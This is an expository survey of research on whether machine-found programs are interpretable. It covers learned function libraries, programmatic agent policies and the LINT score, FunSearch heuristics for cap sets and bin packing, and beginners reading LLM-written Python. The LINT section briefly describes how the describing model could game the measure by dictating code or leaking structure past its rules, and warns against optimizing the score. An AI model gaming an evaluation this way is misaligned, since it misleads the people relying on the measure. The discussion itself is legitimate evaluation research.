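- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

The function that compresses the formulas best is fn0(a, b) = 3 + a × b. If each number, variable and operation counts as one symbol, the formulas shrink from 23 symbols to 17. The body of the new function adds 5, so the total is 22, one fewer than before. But a reader who used to see 3 + 4 × (3 + x) now sees fn0(4, 3 + x) and has to look up fn0. "Parent" and "three plus a product" are both repeated patterns, and length alone doesn't show which of them is a useful concept.

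Stitch runs at least 1,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and uses about a hundredth of the memory. It can also run in repeated rounds, building new functions from earlier ones. Bowers and colleagues judge the resulting libraries by how much they compress the programs, so their results do not show whether people find the code clearer.

### Adding names automatically

LILO combines Stitch with language models. One model writes programs, Stitch finds shared functions in them, and another model gives each function a name and a short description based on examples of its use. In one text-editing task, Stitch produced a function, `fn_42`, that matches a, e, i, o or u. The model renamed it `vowel_regex`, and later functions could then define a consonant as anything that `vowel_regex` doesn't match.

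Grand and colleagues added this step after finding that the language model often did worse when they gave it Stitch's unnamed functions. They had expected a library to help it write programs. The table shows the average share of test tasks solved over three runs, without the exhaustive search that the full system also uses.

| What the language model received | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
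|---|---|---|---|
| No learned library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Library without names | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Library with names and descriptions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |

On text editing, names and descriptions recovered about 10 of the 23 percentage points that the model had lost. They did not change the average on drawing. Even with them, the model did at least slightly worse in all three subjects than it did with no library. Results varied widely between runs, especially on drawing, so only the drop on text editing is large enough to take seriously. The full system, with exhaustive search, did best in every subject.

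Here the reader was an old language model. Grand and colleagues compare the unnamed functions to deliberately obscured code, which would probably confuse people too, but they didn't test whether people understood the named libraries better.

Some of the names were also poor. The model named two functions that draw polygons after how they work (looping, moving and rotating), not what they draw. It named functions one after another, and sometimes carried an idea from one description into another where it was false. It described one function as doubling a length that stays constant.

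A wrong name could do more harm than a meaningless one like `fn_42`, because a reader who trusts it has no reason to look at the code. Researchers could test whether a name misleads people by showing them only the function's name and description, asking them to predict its output, and comparing their predictions with what the function returns.

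## Are programs that control an agent as readable as their authors claim?

A policy is whatever chooses an agent's next action, given the situation the agent is in. When an agent learns from rewards, its policy is usually a neural network, but it can also be a program, known as a programmatic policy. This one controls Karel, the simulated robot that moves around a grid:

```
while noMarkersPresent:
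    turnLeft
    move
    turnRight
    move
```

Karel stands on a staircase and has to find a marker. If it faces right, each round of the loop moves it up one square and right one square, so it climbs a step. The loop ends when it reaches the marker.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis found this program with an automatic search and, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, tested it on readers. Much of its clarity comes from words like `turnLeft` and `noMarkersPresent`, which people chose when designing Karel's language to teach beginners. But every program in the language uses these words, so they can't be the reason some programs are harder to follow than others.

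Researchers have mostly argued that programmatic policies are interpretable by showing examples. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma et al., 2018), which helped start the field, describes such policies as easier to interpret than neural networks. Bashir and colleagues note that later papers often printed a few programs and called them interpretable. A printed example shows that the search can find a readable program, but authors choose their examples, so it doesn't show what the search usually finds. Being a program also doesn't guarantee that a policy is readable, because a neural network is itself a program in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes.

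Trivedi and colleagues had people repair learned Karel programs, and *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported significant results from a user study of a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. Such studies are rare, and some researchers have looked for substitutes.

### Rebuilding a policy from a description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a substitute called the LINT score. One copy of a language model reads a program and describes the agent's behaviour in ordinary English. A second copy receives the description, but not the program, and tries to write a program that behaves the same way. Both copies also receive an account of the programming language. The usual version of the score is the share of situations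 in which the two programs choose the same action:

LINT = (number of states s where π(s) = π′(s)) / (number of states compared),

where π is the original program and π′ the rebuilt one. The states are those that the original program passes through when it runs. An alternative version compares the rewards that the two programs earn. Language models give different answers each time, so the researchers repeat the process. In 2023 they kept the best of five attempts, and in the later study they took the average, which is harder to raise by luck.

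The first copy could cheat by dictating the code. It could even list the weights of a neural network, and the second copy could rebuild the network from them without a description of what the agent does. The researchers therefore require a description in natural language, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions. A third copy checks these conditions, and if the description breaks them, the first copy writes another.

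In one run, the method worked as intended on a program that searches a maze for a marker. According to the description, Karel turns right whenever the way is clear and otherwise turns left until it can go forward. The rebuilt program behaved identically, although its loops and conditions were arranged differently. But the average score over five attempts was only 0.63, because the model didn't always reproduce the original program's behavior.

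The conditions are easier to get around in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, build barracks and train soldiers. A MicroRTS program runs again at every time step and gives orders to each unit. A unit that has an order can't receive another in the same step, so earlier and more deeply nested lines take priority. The researchers forbid the first copy to mention nested loops but ask it to explain which actions have the highest priority. They then tell the second copy that high-priority actions belong in the innermost loops. The first copy's description can therefore reveal the structure of the code without mentioning nested loops.

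A description can also explain the game poorly and still be enough to rebuild the program. One program contained `harvest(25)`, which sends up to 25 workers to gather resources. In the description, units "harvest resources, up to 25 units", which sounds more like a limit on the amount gathered. The second copy wrote `harvest(25)` anyway, and the rebuilt program behaved exactly like the original. A person who had only the description could easily have misunderstood what the 25 limited.

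### Readers of five Karel programs

To test whether LINT's results match people's, Bashir and colleagues recruited 93 volunteers through the mailing lists of two computing departments in different countries. Sixty read MicroRTS programs and 33 read Karel programs. Everyone first studied a tutorial on the game and its language, then answered review questions. For each program, they rated its interpretability from 1 to 5, then chose which of several videos showed the program controlling an agent.

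The Karel programs all came from the same search method and language. The last column gives the average score from the language model when the researchers asked it to rate each program from 0 to 1.

| Program | Lines | Average rating | Chose the right video | LINT | Model's direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 5 | 4.25 | 75% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
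| FourCorners | 12 | 2.94 | 56% | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Seeder | 12 | 2.53 | 66% | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| TopOff | 14 | 3.09 | 31% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

People found the first two programs, including the staircase program above, significantly more interpretable than the other three. The same system can therefore produce both clear and obscure policies, so an author who printed only the StairClimber program would mislead readers.

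A program's rating didn't always match how often people chose the right video for it. People rated TopOff slightly higher than Seeder, but fewer than half as many chose the right video for TopOff. Readers of TopOff may have done no better than chance, which would be 25% with four videos or 33% with three. Some participants said they could easily rule out wrong videos for Seeder, which probably raised its result.

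TopOff's task is to add a second marker wherever there is already one on the bottom row of the grid. This is the program:

```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if markersPresent:
        while rightIsClear:
            move
            move
        putMarker
        while not leftIsClear:
            turnLeft
            move
            turnLeft
            move
            turnRight
    move
```

Neither inner loop runs while Karel travels right along the bottom row, though both look important. The edge of the grid is always on Karel's right, so `rightIsClear` is false, and the space on its left is open, so `not leftIsClear` is false too. Without the loops, the program has five lines, as many as StairClimber. Karel moves, then ten times over adds a marker if there is already one there and moves again. A reader can tell that the loops don't run only by picturing which way Karel faces. The loops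 are a kind of bloat, but ordinary simplification of the text wouldn't remove them, because they could run in another grid.

LINT separated the two clearer programs from the others. Its correlations with people's ratings (0.447) and with their choice of video (0.204) were both statistically significant. But each person's answer counts as separate evidence in these correlations, even though there were only five programs. The results are therefore better evidence that these five programs differ than that LINT would rank a sixth correctly.

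Scores near zero are also hard to interpret. Karel has five actions, so a program that picked one at random would match the original about 20% of the time. A match rate of 1% suggests that the whole rebuilt program went badly wrong, perhaps because it stopped early or fell a step behind the original. Such a score doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the description captured.

Asking the model for a rating was not useful, because its ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.02) or their choice of video (−0.03). It scored TopOff higher than Maze, although people did much better on Maze. Making the model rebuild the program at least tests whether its description contains the information needed to do so.

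### Adding useless code on purpose

Obfuscating code means making it hard to understand without changing what it does. Bashir and colleagues used obfuscation to test LINT on programs that should be less interpretable. They added code that had no effect. For example, the main loop in StairClimber runs only when no marker is present, and they put a loop inside it that runs only when a marker is present.

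With no added code, the rebuilt programs matched the originals on 72% of actions for MicroRTS and 33% for Karel. Adding a few useless lines lowered these figures to 65% and 18%, and adding more lowered them to 58% and 9%. The LINT score therefore falls when code is obfuscated, but this kind of obfuscation also makes programs longer, so we can't tell from this test whether the score fell because the code was confusing or because there was more of it. To separate the two, the researchers would need to obscure programs without changing their length, for instance by replacing familiar names.

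The MicroRTS readers saw two learned programs, each with and without a large amount of added code.

| Program | Lines | Average rating | Chose the right video | LINT | Model's direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, original | 11 | 3.90 | 56% | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| First, with added code | 23 | 3.40 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second, original | 11 | 3.90 | 59% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Second, with added code | 23 | 3.19 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

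Ratings fell significantly for both programs. The share of right answers also fell, by 6 points for one and 19 for the other, but neither drop was statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people dislike padded programs than that they misunderstand them, although a 19-point drop would matter if a larger study confirmed it. LINT's correlations were weaker here than on Karel, at 0.278 with ratings and 0.126 with right answers. The language model, when asked for a rating, scored both padded programs higher than the originals.

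Even the original programs were harder to understand than they looked. The first program starts by sending two workers to gather resources and leaving every other unit idle. Later lines have units attack, build a barracks and train soldiers. But under the language's rules, no worker is then free to build the barracks, so no soldiers can be trained. A reader who took each line at face value would look for a video with an army.

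Bashir and colleagues also counted lines, loops and conditions, and concluded that none of these counts reliably reflects interpretability. Their main evidence is a comparison with three short C programs and three programs that do the same jobs but won a contest for obscure C code. For sorting the letters in a piece of text, the clear program has 16 lines and the contest entry has 4. The longer C programs are clearer, whereas people preferred the shorter learned policies.

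The comparison shows that someone can write a program that is both short and unreadable. It is weaker evidence about learned policies, because the researchers didn't ask anyone to read the C programs and instead assumed that the contest entries were not interpretable at all and the ordinary versions were completely interpretable. Among the five Karel programs, nine pairs differed in length, and in all nine more people chose the right video for the shorter program. LINT's order matched the video results in eight of the ten possible pairs. LINT matched people's ratings better than length did, agreeing on nine of the ten pairs, while length agreed on seven of the nine that differed in length. Five programs are too few to choose between the two measures, but the results don't support dismissing length.

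All these LINT scores come from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer one. A better model could probably describe and rebuild FourCorners or TopOff, which would raise their scores without making the programs easier for people to understand. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on a particular model's knowledge and thinking time, which may differ from those of the program's users. They also warn against using LINT as a search target, because the first model could then learn to pass on code that no person would understand.

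### Running time and file size instead of readers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained smaller policies to imitate neural networks and wrote each one out as a Python program. They measured how long a computer takes to work out one action and how many bytes the program takes up, without using people or language models. These measurements are proxies for simulatability, assuming that a person will find a policy harder to work through if it takes a computer longer to run or has more text.

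Before measuring a policy, they "unfold" it by writing out its operations one by one. Otherwise a neural network could count as a short program, since a single call to a mathematical library can perform thousands of multiplications.

The two measures roughly match Lipton's two kinds of simulatability, with bytes for the whole model and running time for a single decision. They can disagree. TopOff's unused loops make up more than half its lines but add almost nothing to its running time, because the computer only checks their conditions and moves on. For a person, working out that the loops never run may be the hardest part of understanding the program.

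Kohler and colleagues found that no type of policy offered the best balance between simplicity and performance on every task. Policies that scored as more interpretable on their measures sometimes performed better than those that scored as less interpretable. This suggests that designers should compare several types of policy for each new task.

They found that the proxies' results were similar to the conclusions of earlier user studies, but didn't test the same programs on people. The earlier studies mostly compared different types of model, such as trees and neural networks. This agreement is evidence that the proxies can tell very different models apart, but it doesn't show that they can tell which of two Karel programs a person will find easier to understand.

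Neither measure takes account of whether the parts of a program mean anything. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give an example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. A neural network turns the picture on the screen into 16 numbers, and a decision tree learns to imitate the original policy from those numbers. In one situation, the tree makes three comparisons:

- feature 13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81
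- feature 7 is 0, which is at most 1.97
- feature 11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08

It then chooses action 7. Anyone can check these steps in a few seconds, so the tree is simulatable. But it isn't decomposable, because the features have no agreed meaning. Nobody can tell from the tree whether Ms. Pac-Man is running from a ghost or heading for a pellet. Qian and colleagues leave giving the features a meaning to future work.

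They also ran a study in which 50 people worked out the tree's choices in four situations and then rated how much they trusted it. This tests people directly, unlike the proxies. But the study used only one kind of model in one game, so it can't show whether smaller policies are easier to follow.

### A factory scheduler in three branches

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, present a more practical use of programmatic policies. Their system, ProRL, learns programs for job shop scheduling, the problem of deciding which job each factory machine should work on next so that everything finishes as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules for this, such as taking the job with the shortest next step. A ProRL program doesn't choose jobs itself. It looks at the state of the factory and picks one of five such rules. This is an example:

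```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest steps remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest next step
```

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of steps that are ready to start. LD measures the variation in machine loads, JD the variation in the remaining times of jobs, and ST the variation in the remaining times of individual steps.

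Programs like this perform well. On standard problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules took about 1% longer than the best known ones, compared with about 8% for the best single rule and 7% for a neural network that chose among the same rules.

The program isn't easy to predict, even though it is short, its variables have definitions, and factory planners already know the rules it chooses between. When all five variables are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, so the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the program picks the job with the fewest steps remaining, which may be a very different job. Following the program by hand takes five or ten multiplications per decision, and a problem with 100 jobs and 20 machines needs 2,000 decisions.

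The names can also mislead. Hu and colleagues call LD "machine load balance", but it is zero when all machines are equally loaded and rises as the loads become more uneven, so a planner who trusted the name would get its effect backwards.

Hu and colleagues call such programs interpretable partly because researchers generally regard linear formulas as transparent, and because the signs of the weights show which way each variable pushes the decision. They accept that people struggle with large programs, so they allow at most four levels of conditions, but a program can still have 15 conditions with six numbers each, or 90 numbers in all. To support this claim of interpretability, they also had ChatGPT-4.1 explain the example program in words, and drew a map of 20,000 situations in which the three rules formed separate clusters. The clusters are weak evidence, because any program of this form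 divides the possible situations into regions with straight boundaries, whether or not a person can say what the regions mean.

Bashir and colleagues had expected people with general programming experience to be unable to interpret this type of program, because it chains several weighted sums together. They thought experts might understand small programs whose sums use few variables, but each condition in the ProRL example uses all five. Neither group tested its view on readers, though Hu and colleagues call studies with people valuable future work. Factory planners would be the obvious participants, and since ProRL learns a new program for each scheduling problem, the study should also measure how long they take to understand one.

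## Can experts explain programs found by language-model search?

Most of the readers in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online, and specialists might have been able to explain programs that these readers could not. A few specialists have closely studied programs found by language-model search. Mathematicians learned something new from one of these programs, but two computer scientists had to watch what another one did to make sense of it, even though it was only four lines long.

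### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites one function over and over. A person first supplies code that scores solutions, and usually a skeleton, which is a complete program except for the function that makes the key decisions. In the examples below, that function gives each option a priority, and the skeleton takes the option with the highest one. The search then repeats these steps:

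1. Choose at random one of several separate populations of programs, called islands.
2. Choose two programs from that island, favouring high scores and, among programs with identical scores on every test input, short ones.
3. Put both programs in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the header of a new function with an empty body.
4. Have the language model write the body.
5. Run the new program on the test inputs. Discard it if it takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise add it to the island with its score.

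Every four hours, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. The published results took around a million samples from the language model.

The search groups programs with identical scores, then picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. If one group's score is higher than another's by T, the search is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it. The preference for short programs applies only within a group, so brevity never makes up for a lower score. The search measures length in characters, so a variable called `remaining_space` counts against a program more than one called `r`.

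Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch looks, in a loose sense, for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, and that its programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. One of their programs, only a few lines long, generates a set of 237,984 vectors. Almost any program would be easier to read than a list of that many vectors. The researchers also edited the programs in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* to make them more readable, removing unused lines, renaming some variables and adding comments.

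AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, works similarly. According to *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), it gives the language model one program to improve, along with a few earlier programs and all their scores. The model proposes edits, each giving lines to find and their replacements. AlphaEvolve can also optimize for several objectives at once, so a designer can ask for simplicity as well as accuracy.

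### A symmetry in the code

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors, with entries of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors add up to zero. The vectors are added entry by entry, counting 3 as 0, 4 as 1 and so on. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size four. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 vectors until FunSearch found one with 512. Only 4 of 140 runs found one of that size.

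The program that produced the set gives each of the 6,561 possible vectors a priority, and the skeleton adds them in that order, skipping any that would break the rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the priority changes when a vector has the same entry at two positions equally far from its ends. They called such a match a reflection and used reflections to construct the set by hand. The set has four groups of 128 vectors, and one group contains every vector with no zeros and at least two reflections.

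The hand-written construction is about as long as the program it explains. It is clearer because each part specifies which vectors belong to the set. In the original program, whether a vector is included depends on its priority and on all the vectors that the skeleton has already added.

The symmetry came from a related problem. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, a rate measured by the capacity, C. They can prove that C is at least a certain size by finding an "admissible set", a collection of vectors that shows how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a program that builds an admissible set whose vectors have 12 entries each. One condition in the program lowers a vector's priority by 6.3 whenever an entry is 2 and the entries four and eight places before it are both 1.

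The conditions compare entries four places apart, wrapping around from the first entry to the last. If the first entry is number 0, entries 0, 4 and 8 form a group, as do 1, 5 and 9, and so on. The researchers noticed this grouping in the code, then checked the set and found that rotating the three entries within any group left the set unchanged.

The researchers then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so the search could handle vectors with 15 and 24 entries. The first program had raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. Most of the improvement therefore came after people had read the code. The bound is still far below the best upper bound, 2.756.

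This is good evidence that experts can learn from a program found by search, but the researchers understood only part of this one. The grouping doesn't explain why the program subtracts 6.3 or why other lines use powers of 0.98, and the researchers didn't need to know. They were also exceptionally qualified to read the program, since one of them, Jordan Ellenberg, had helped prove the upper bound.

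Shortness may have helped here by guiding the search, rather than by making the text easier to read. Fewer than 1% of the full admissible sets of this size are symmetric, but all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that this is because symmetric sets take less information to specify. If so, a preference for short programs leads the search to solutions with a pattern that a mathematician can find.

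### A long heuristic and a short one

FunSearch also produced heuristics for online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go straight into a bin with enough room. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with room, and best fit, which uses the bin that would have the least space left. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tried to work out why FunSearch's heuristics beat these rules.

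The heuristic they call c12 is for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. It has 11 branches, each of which gives a bin a priority according to the gap that the item would leave. Herrmann and Pallez found that five of the branches never make a difference. Without them, and with `gap` standing for the space left over, it reads:

```
if gap <= 2: return 4
elif gap <= 3: return 3
elif gap <= 5: return 2
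elif gap <= 7: return 1
elif gap <= 21: return 0.98
else: return 0.99
```

The heuristic chooses a bin that leaves a gap of 7 or less if there is one. Otherwise it takes the first bin that leaves a gap above 21. It never leaves a gap between 8 and 21, because an empty bin is always available and has a priority of 0.99. The deleted branches divided this range into smaller steps with priorities from 0.9 to 0.98, but the differences between these priorities never affected which bin was chosen.

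Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when two bins have 55 and 70 units of space left. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15, too small for any later item because every item has a size of at least 20. The heuristic c12 puts it in the second bin, leaving a gap of 30, where another item may fit. With 500 items, c12 used about 2% fewer bins than best fit on average. With fewer than 90 items it did worse, because too few items arrived to fill the gaps it had left.

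Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described this strategy in outline, so in this case experts did understand the program. The supplement also includes a shorter heuristic for the same data, which performs slightly worse than c12 but still better than first fit and best fit. For an item of size s and a bin with space b left, it calculates

1.56b − s − 4 ln b + 0.16.

If the result is more than s, the heuristic replaces it with 0.56s. It then chooses the bin with the lowest number.

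For an item of size 40, the formula gives higher numbers to bins with more space, and the heuristic changes every number above 40 to 22.4. Bins that would be left with a gap of 9 or less get numbers below 22.4, while bins that would be left with a gap of at least 22 have their numbers changed to 22.4. The heuristic picks the bin with the lowest number, so it prefers a tight fit, then the first bin that would be left with a gap of at least 22, and avoids gaps between those sizes.

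This is the same strategy as c12's, except that the limits depend on the item. For an item of size 60, they are 10 and 29. A reader has to calculate these limits because they don't appear in the code. c12's limits are written in its code, which is many lines longer.

### The neighbouring bin

FunSearch's best heuristic for another set of items, which Herrmann and Pallez call c14, is harder still. The bins have size 100, and the item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, with most of them in the middle of the range and few small ones. With 5,000 items, c14 used only 0.68% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.98% for best fit. Between the header and the final `return`, it has only three lines. For an item of size s and a bin with space b left, where m is the most space left in any bin, they do the following:

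1. Give the bin a score of (b − m)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
2. Make the score negative if b is greater than s.
3. Subtract the score that the previous bin in the list had after the second line.

The first line gives every bin a positive score, which is usually lower for emptier bins. The second keeps the score positive only for bins that the item fits exactly. If the program stopped there, it would use an exact fit when it could and otherwise nearly always open a new bin. But the third line makes each bin's score depend on its neighbour's.

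Suppose an item of size 40 arrives, and the bins that can hold it are two used bins with 45 and 70 left and an empty bin with 100 left. The table shows the scores for both orders of the two used bins.

| Space left, in list order | After two lines | After the third line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 70, 100 | −76.9, −25.6, −6.4 | −76.9, 51.3, 19.2 | The bin with 70 left |
| 70, 45, 100 | −25.6, −76.9, −6.4 | −25.6, −51.3, 70.5 | The empty bin |

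Given the same item and the same bins, the program makes different choices depending only on which used bin comes first. This order is irrelevant to the problem.

Herrmann and Pallez found that they could no longer interpret the heuristic from its code alone once they reached the third line. They then ran experiments, and report only the ones that helped. In one, they packed 50,000 items and compared each of c14's choices with that of worst fit, which puts each item in the emptiest bin already in use. When both put the item in a used bin, they mostly chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit did not, typically when worst fit's bin would have had less than about 20 units of space left.

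c14 roughly follows this rule: it puts an item in a bin that it fits exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the emptiest used bin if that would leave a gap of more than about 20, and a new bin if not. This is close to c12's strategy, but the number 20 appears nowhere in the code, and c14's actual choices differ noticeably from this description.

They had similar trouble with a heuristic from *Evolution of Heuristics* (EoH), a later system in which a language model develops ideas in plain English alongside the code. The program has descriptive variable names and comments, but they don't always help. One line adds 0.8 instead of 0.3 to the score of any bin where the gap would be more than three times the item's size. This makes the program more likely to choose that bin, but the comment describes the term as a penalty for large bins.

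### A simpler rule with two numbers

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote the shared strategy as a rule with two adjustable limits, a and b:

- If a bin would have a gap of at most a, use the one with the tightest fit.
- Otherwise, choose among the bins that would have a gap of at least b, using first fit, best fit or worst fit.
- If there is no such bin, open a new one.

They tried many values of a and b on each kind of data, which took a few minutes on a laptop. For c12's items, the best version used first fit with a = 5 and b = 24. On average it needed 2.71% fewer bins than best fit and 0.71% fewer than c12. For c14's items, the best version used worst fit with a = 1 and b = 21, and needed 3.39% fewer bins than best fit, 0.12% fewer than c14 and 0.15% fewer than the EoH heuristic.

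The last two margins are so small that they might come from the careful choice of a and b. The rule also did better than c12 and c14 on other distributions of items, but Herrmann and Pallez adjusted the rule for each distribution and not FunSearch's heuristics. With few items, the rule can waste space as c12 does. Still, a rule that people can explain in three sentences does at least as well as the programs from the search.

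The table compares the programs as Herrmann and Pallez print them, with McCabe's metric worked out for the part that scores a bin.

| Heuristic | Lines | McCabe's metric | Could experts find its strategy in the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c12 | 25 | 11 | Yes |
| c14 | 5 | 1 | No, only by experiment |
| EoH | 10 | 1 | No |
| Two limits with first fit | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Two limits with worst fit | 11 | 4 | Yes |

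The hardest program to explain is also the shortest. It has the lowest possible McCabe score because it makes decisions through arithmetic on whole lists, which the metric doesn't count as branching. The clearest programs are of intermediate length. Most of c12's length comes from steps that a reader can skip, while the two-limit rule is a few lines longer than c14 because it states each case separately.

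### Readable or interpretable?

Herrmann and Pallez distinguish reading an algorithm from interpreting it. They count a program as interpretable only if people can see the reasons for its behaviour and gain new knowledge from it. By this standard c14 is readable but not interpretable, and they argue that they had to study it as they would a black box.

They also quote a more modest definition from Been Kim and co-authors, under which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They apply it by asking whether someone who saw the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit. This is harder than predicting which bin the program will choose. Anyone with a calculator can work out c14's next choice, as in the table above, so it is simulatable for a single item. But experts couldn't tell from the code what the overall strategy was or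 why it works.

Some of the disagreement with Romera-Paredes and colleagues is about what to compare the programs with. They claimed that programs are easier to understand than a list of numbers, which makes sense for cap sets, where the list is the alternative. In bin packing, the alternatives are rules such as best fit, and c14 is much harder to understand than those. Herrmann and Pallez accept that their work resembles the process Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend, in which a search produces a program and researchers look for useful features in it. They add that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find one.

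The two researchers in this case study were testing a claim they doubted, and other specialists might have understood c14 sooner. But the difficulty doesn't depend only on the researchers' judgement, because the limit of about 20 doesn't appear in the text.

### Programs that describe how players behave

Scientists can also use program search to find programs that predict a person's or animal's choices, then read them for clues about how the person or animal decides. In 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and co-authors used FunSearch to find symbolic models of human and animal behaviour, which they selected mainly for accuracy. Wang and colleagues followed this work using AlphaEvolve and made simplicity a second objective.

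The researchers used an existing data set in which 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 computer opponents. A player could exploit any of these opponents by tracking the patterns in its moves. The researchers also had four language models from 2025 play the same opponents, then searched for programs that predicted each player's next move. A program could have up to ten adjustable numbers, which the system fitted to the data.

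The researchers measured simplicity by Halstead effort, which rises with the number and variety of symbols in a program. Many programs predicted almost equally well, so to choose one to read, they took the simplest program on the trade-off front between accuracy and simplicity whose accuracy score was within 0.005 of the best. The score is roughly the typical probability that a program assigns to the move the player made, so random guessing scores 0.333. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491.

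All the chosen programs predict the opponent's next move and learn which moves have worked well. They differ mainly in how much they record about the opponent.

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each other move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | 27 |

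The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the language models keep a more detailed model of the opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order. Each move comes up a third of the time, so the three counts don't help predict the next one, while the nine counts soon reveal the pattern. But the program for people can learn to beat this opponent too, because it separately records how well each move has worked after each combination of previous moves. So the difference in opponent models can't fully explain the gap in wins against every opponent.

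Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses rather than accounts of what happens inside a player. To check that their choice of program wasn't a fluke, they had a language model list the main ideas in the other good programs fitted to people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of these programs learned the value of moves, and most of the ones with a good fit modelled the opponent.

The preference for simplicity may have affected the finding. If a more detailed opponent model had improved the predictions for people by only 0.004, the rule would have favoured the simpler program and the table would look the same. The programs for language models did predict people's moves significantly worse than the program for people, even after the researchers refitted them, which suggests a real difference. But the programs also differ in other ways, such as that only those for language models learn from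 what the moves they didn't choose would have earned.

Halstead effort is also an uncertain guide to which program is easiest to understand. Creating and using a table of 27 numbers takes only a few more symbols than a list of three, but someone tracing the program by hand would have far more to keep track of. The language model's instructions also conflicted with the measure. The model was told to use descriptive names and put each step on its own line, so that a fellow scientist could understand the program. Long names don't increase Halstead effort, but giving an intermediate result its own name and line adds symbols, so the program counts as more complex.

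Rmus and co-authors used a statistical criterion that penalises a model for each value it estimates from the data. Wang and colleagues point out that this wouldn't have helped them, because all their programs had the same number of these values. They report that including Halstead effort made the programs more interpretable, but this was their own judgement, which they didn't test on other readers. They did learn something specific by reading the programs, as the mathematicians did with admissible sets. The mathematicians could check the symmetry directly, but a program that predicts a player's moves may still be wrong about how the player chooses them.

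## How well do people understand everyday code written by a language model?

Language models write most of their code without an evolutionary search. A programmer describes a task, the model returns a function, and the programmer decides whether to use it. Such a function usually follows a familiar method, so it should be easier to understand than the bin-packing heuristics that puzzled experts. People still often misread it. It may be too long or use constructs they don't know, or they may struggle because they took no part in writing it.

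### Beginners and compact Python

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course. In each of five tasks, students first read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. They then read code that Code Llama, a 2023 model, had written for the same problem, and predicted what the code would return for those inputs. The researchers reminded them that the code might contain mistakes, and in half of the tasks it did. To pass either part of a task, a student had to get all three predictions right.

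Students passed the description part in 59% of the 160 tasks, but the code part in only 32.5%. Even when they understood the description, they failed on the code 58% of the time. When the code was correct, both parts had the same answers, so a student could pass the code part without reading the code. The 32.5% may therefore overstate how much of the code students understood.

One faulty function was supposed to spell each word in a list backwards and then sort the list. Without its comments, it reads:

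```
def reverseWords(words):
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    words.sort()
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    return words
```

The notation `word[::-1]` means the word spelled backwards. Given "cat" and "dog", the function should return "god" and "tac". But it reverses the words again after sorting them, so it returns "dog" and "cat". A student who assumed the code did what the description asked would get this wrong. Of the 32 students, 29 made this kind of mistake at least once, giving the same answer for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three of them said they had assumed the code was right.

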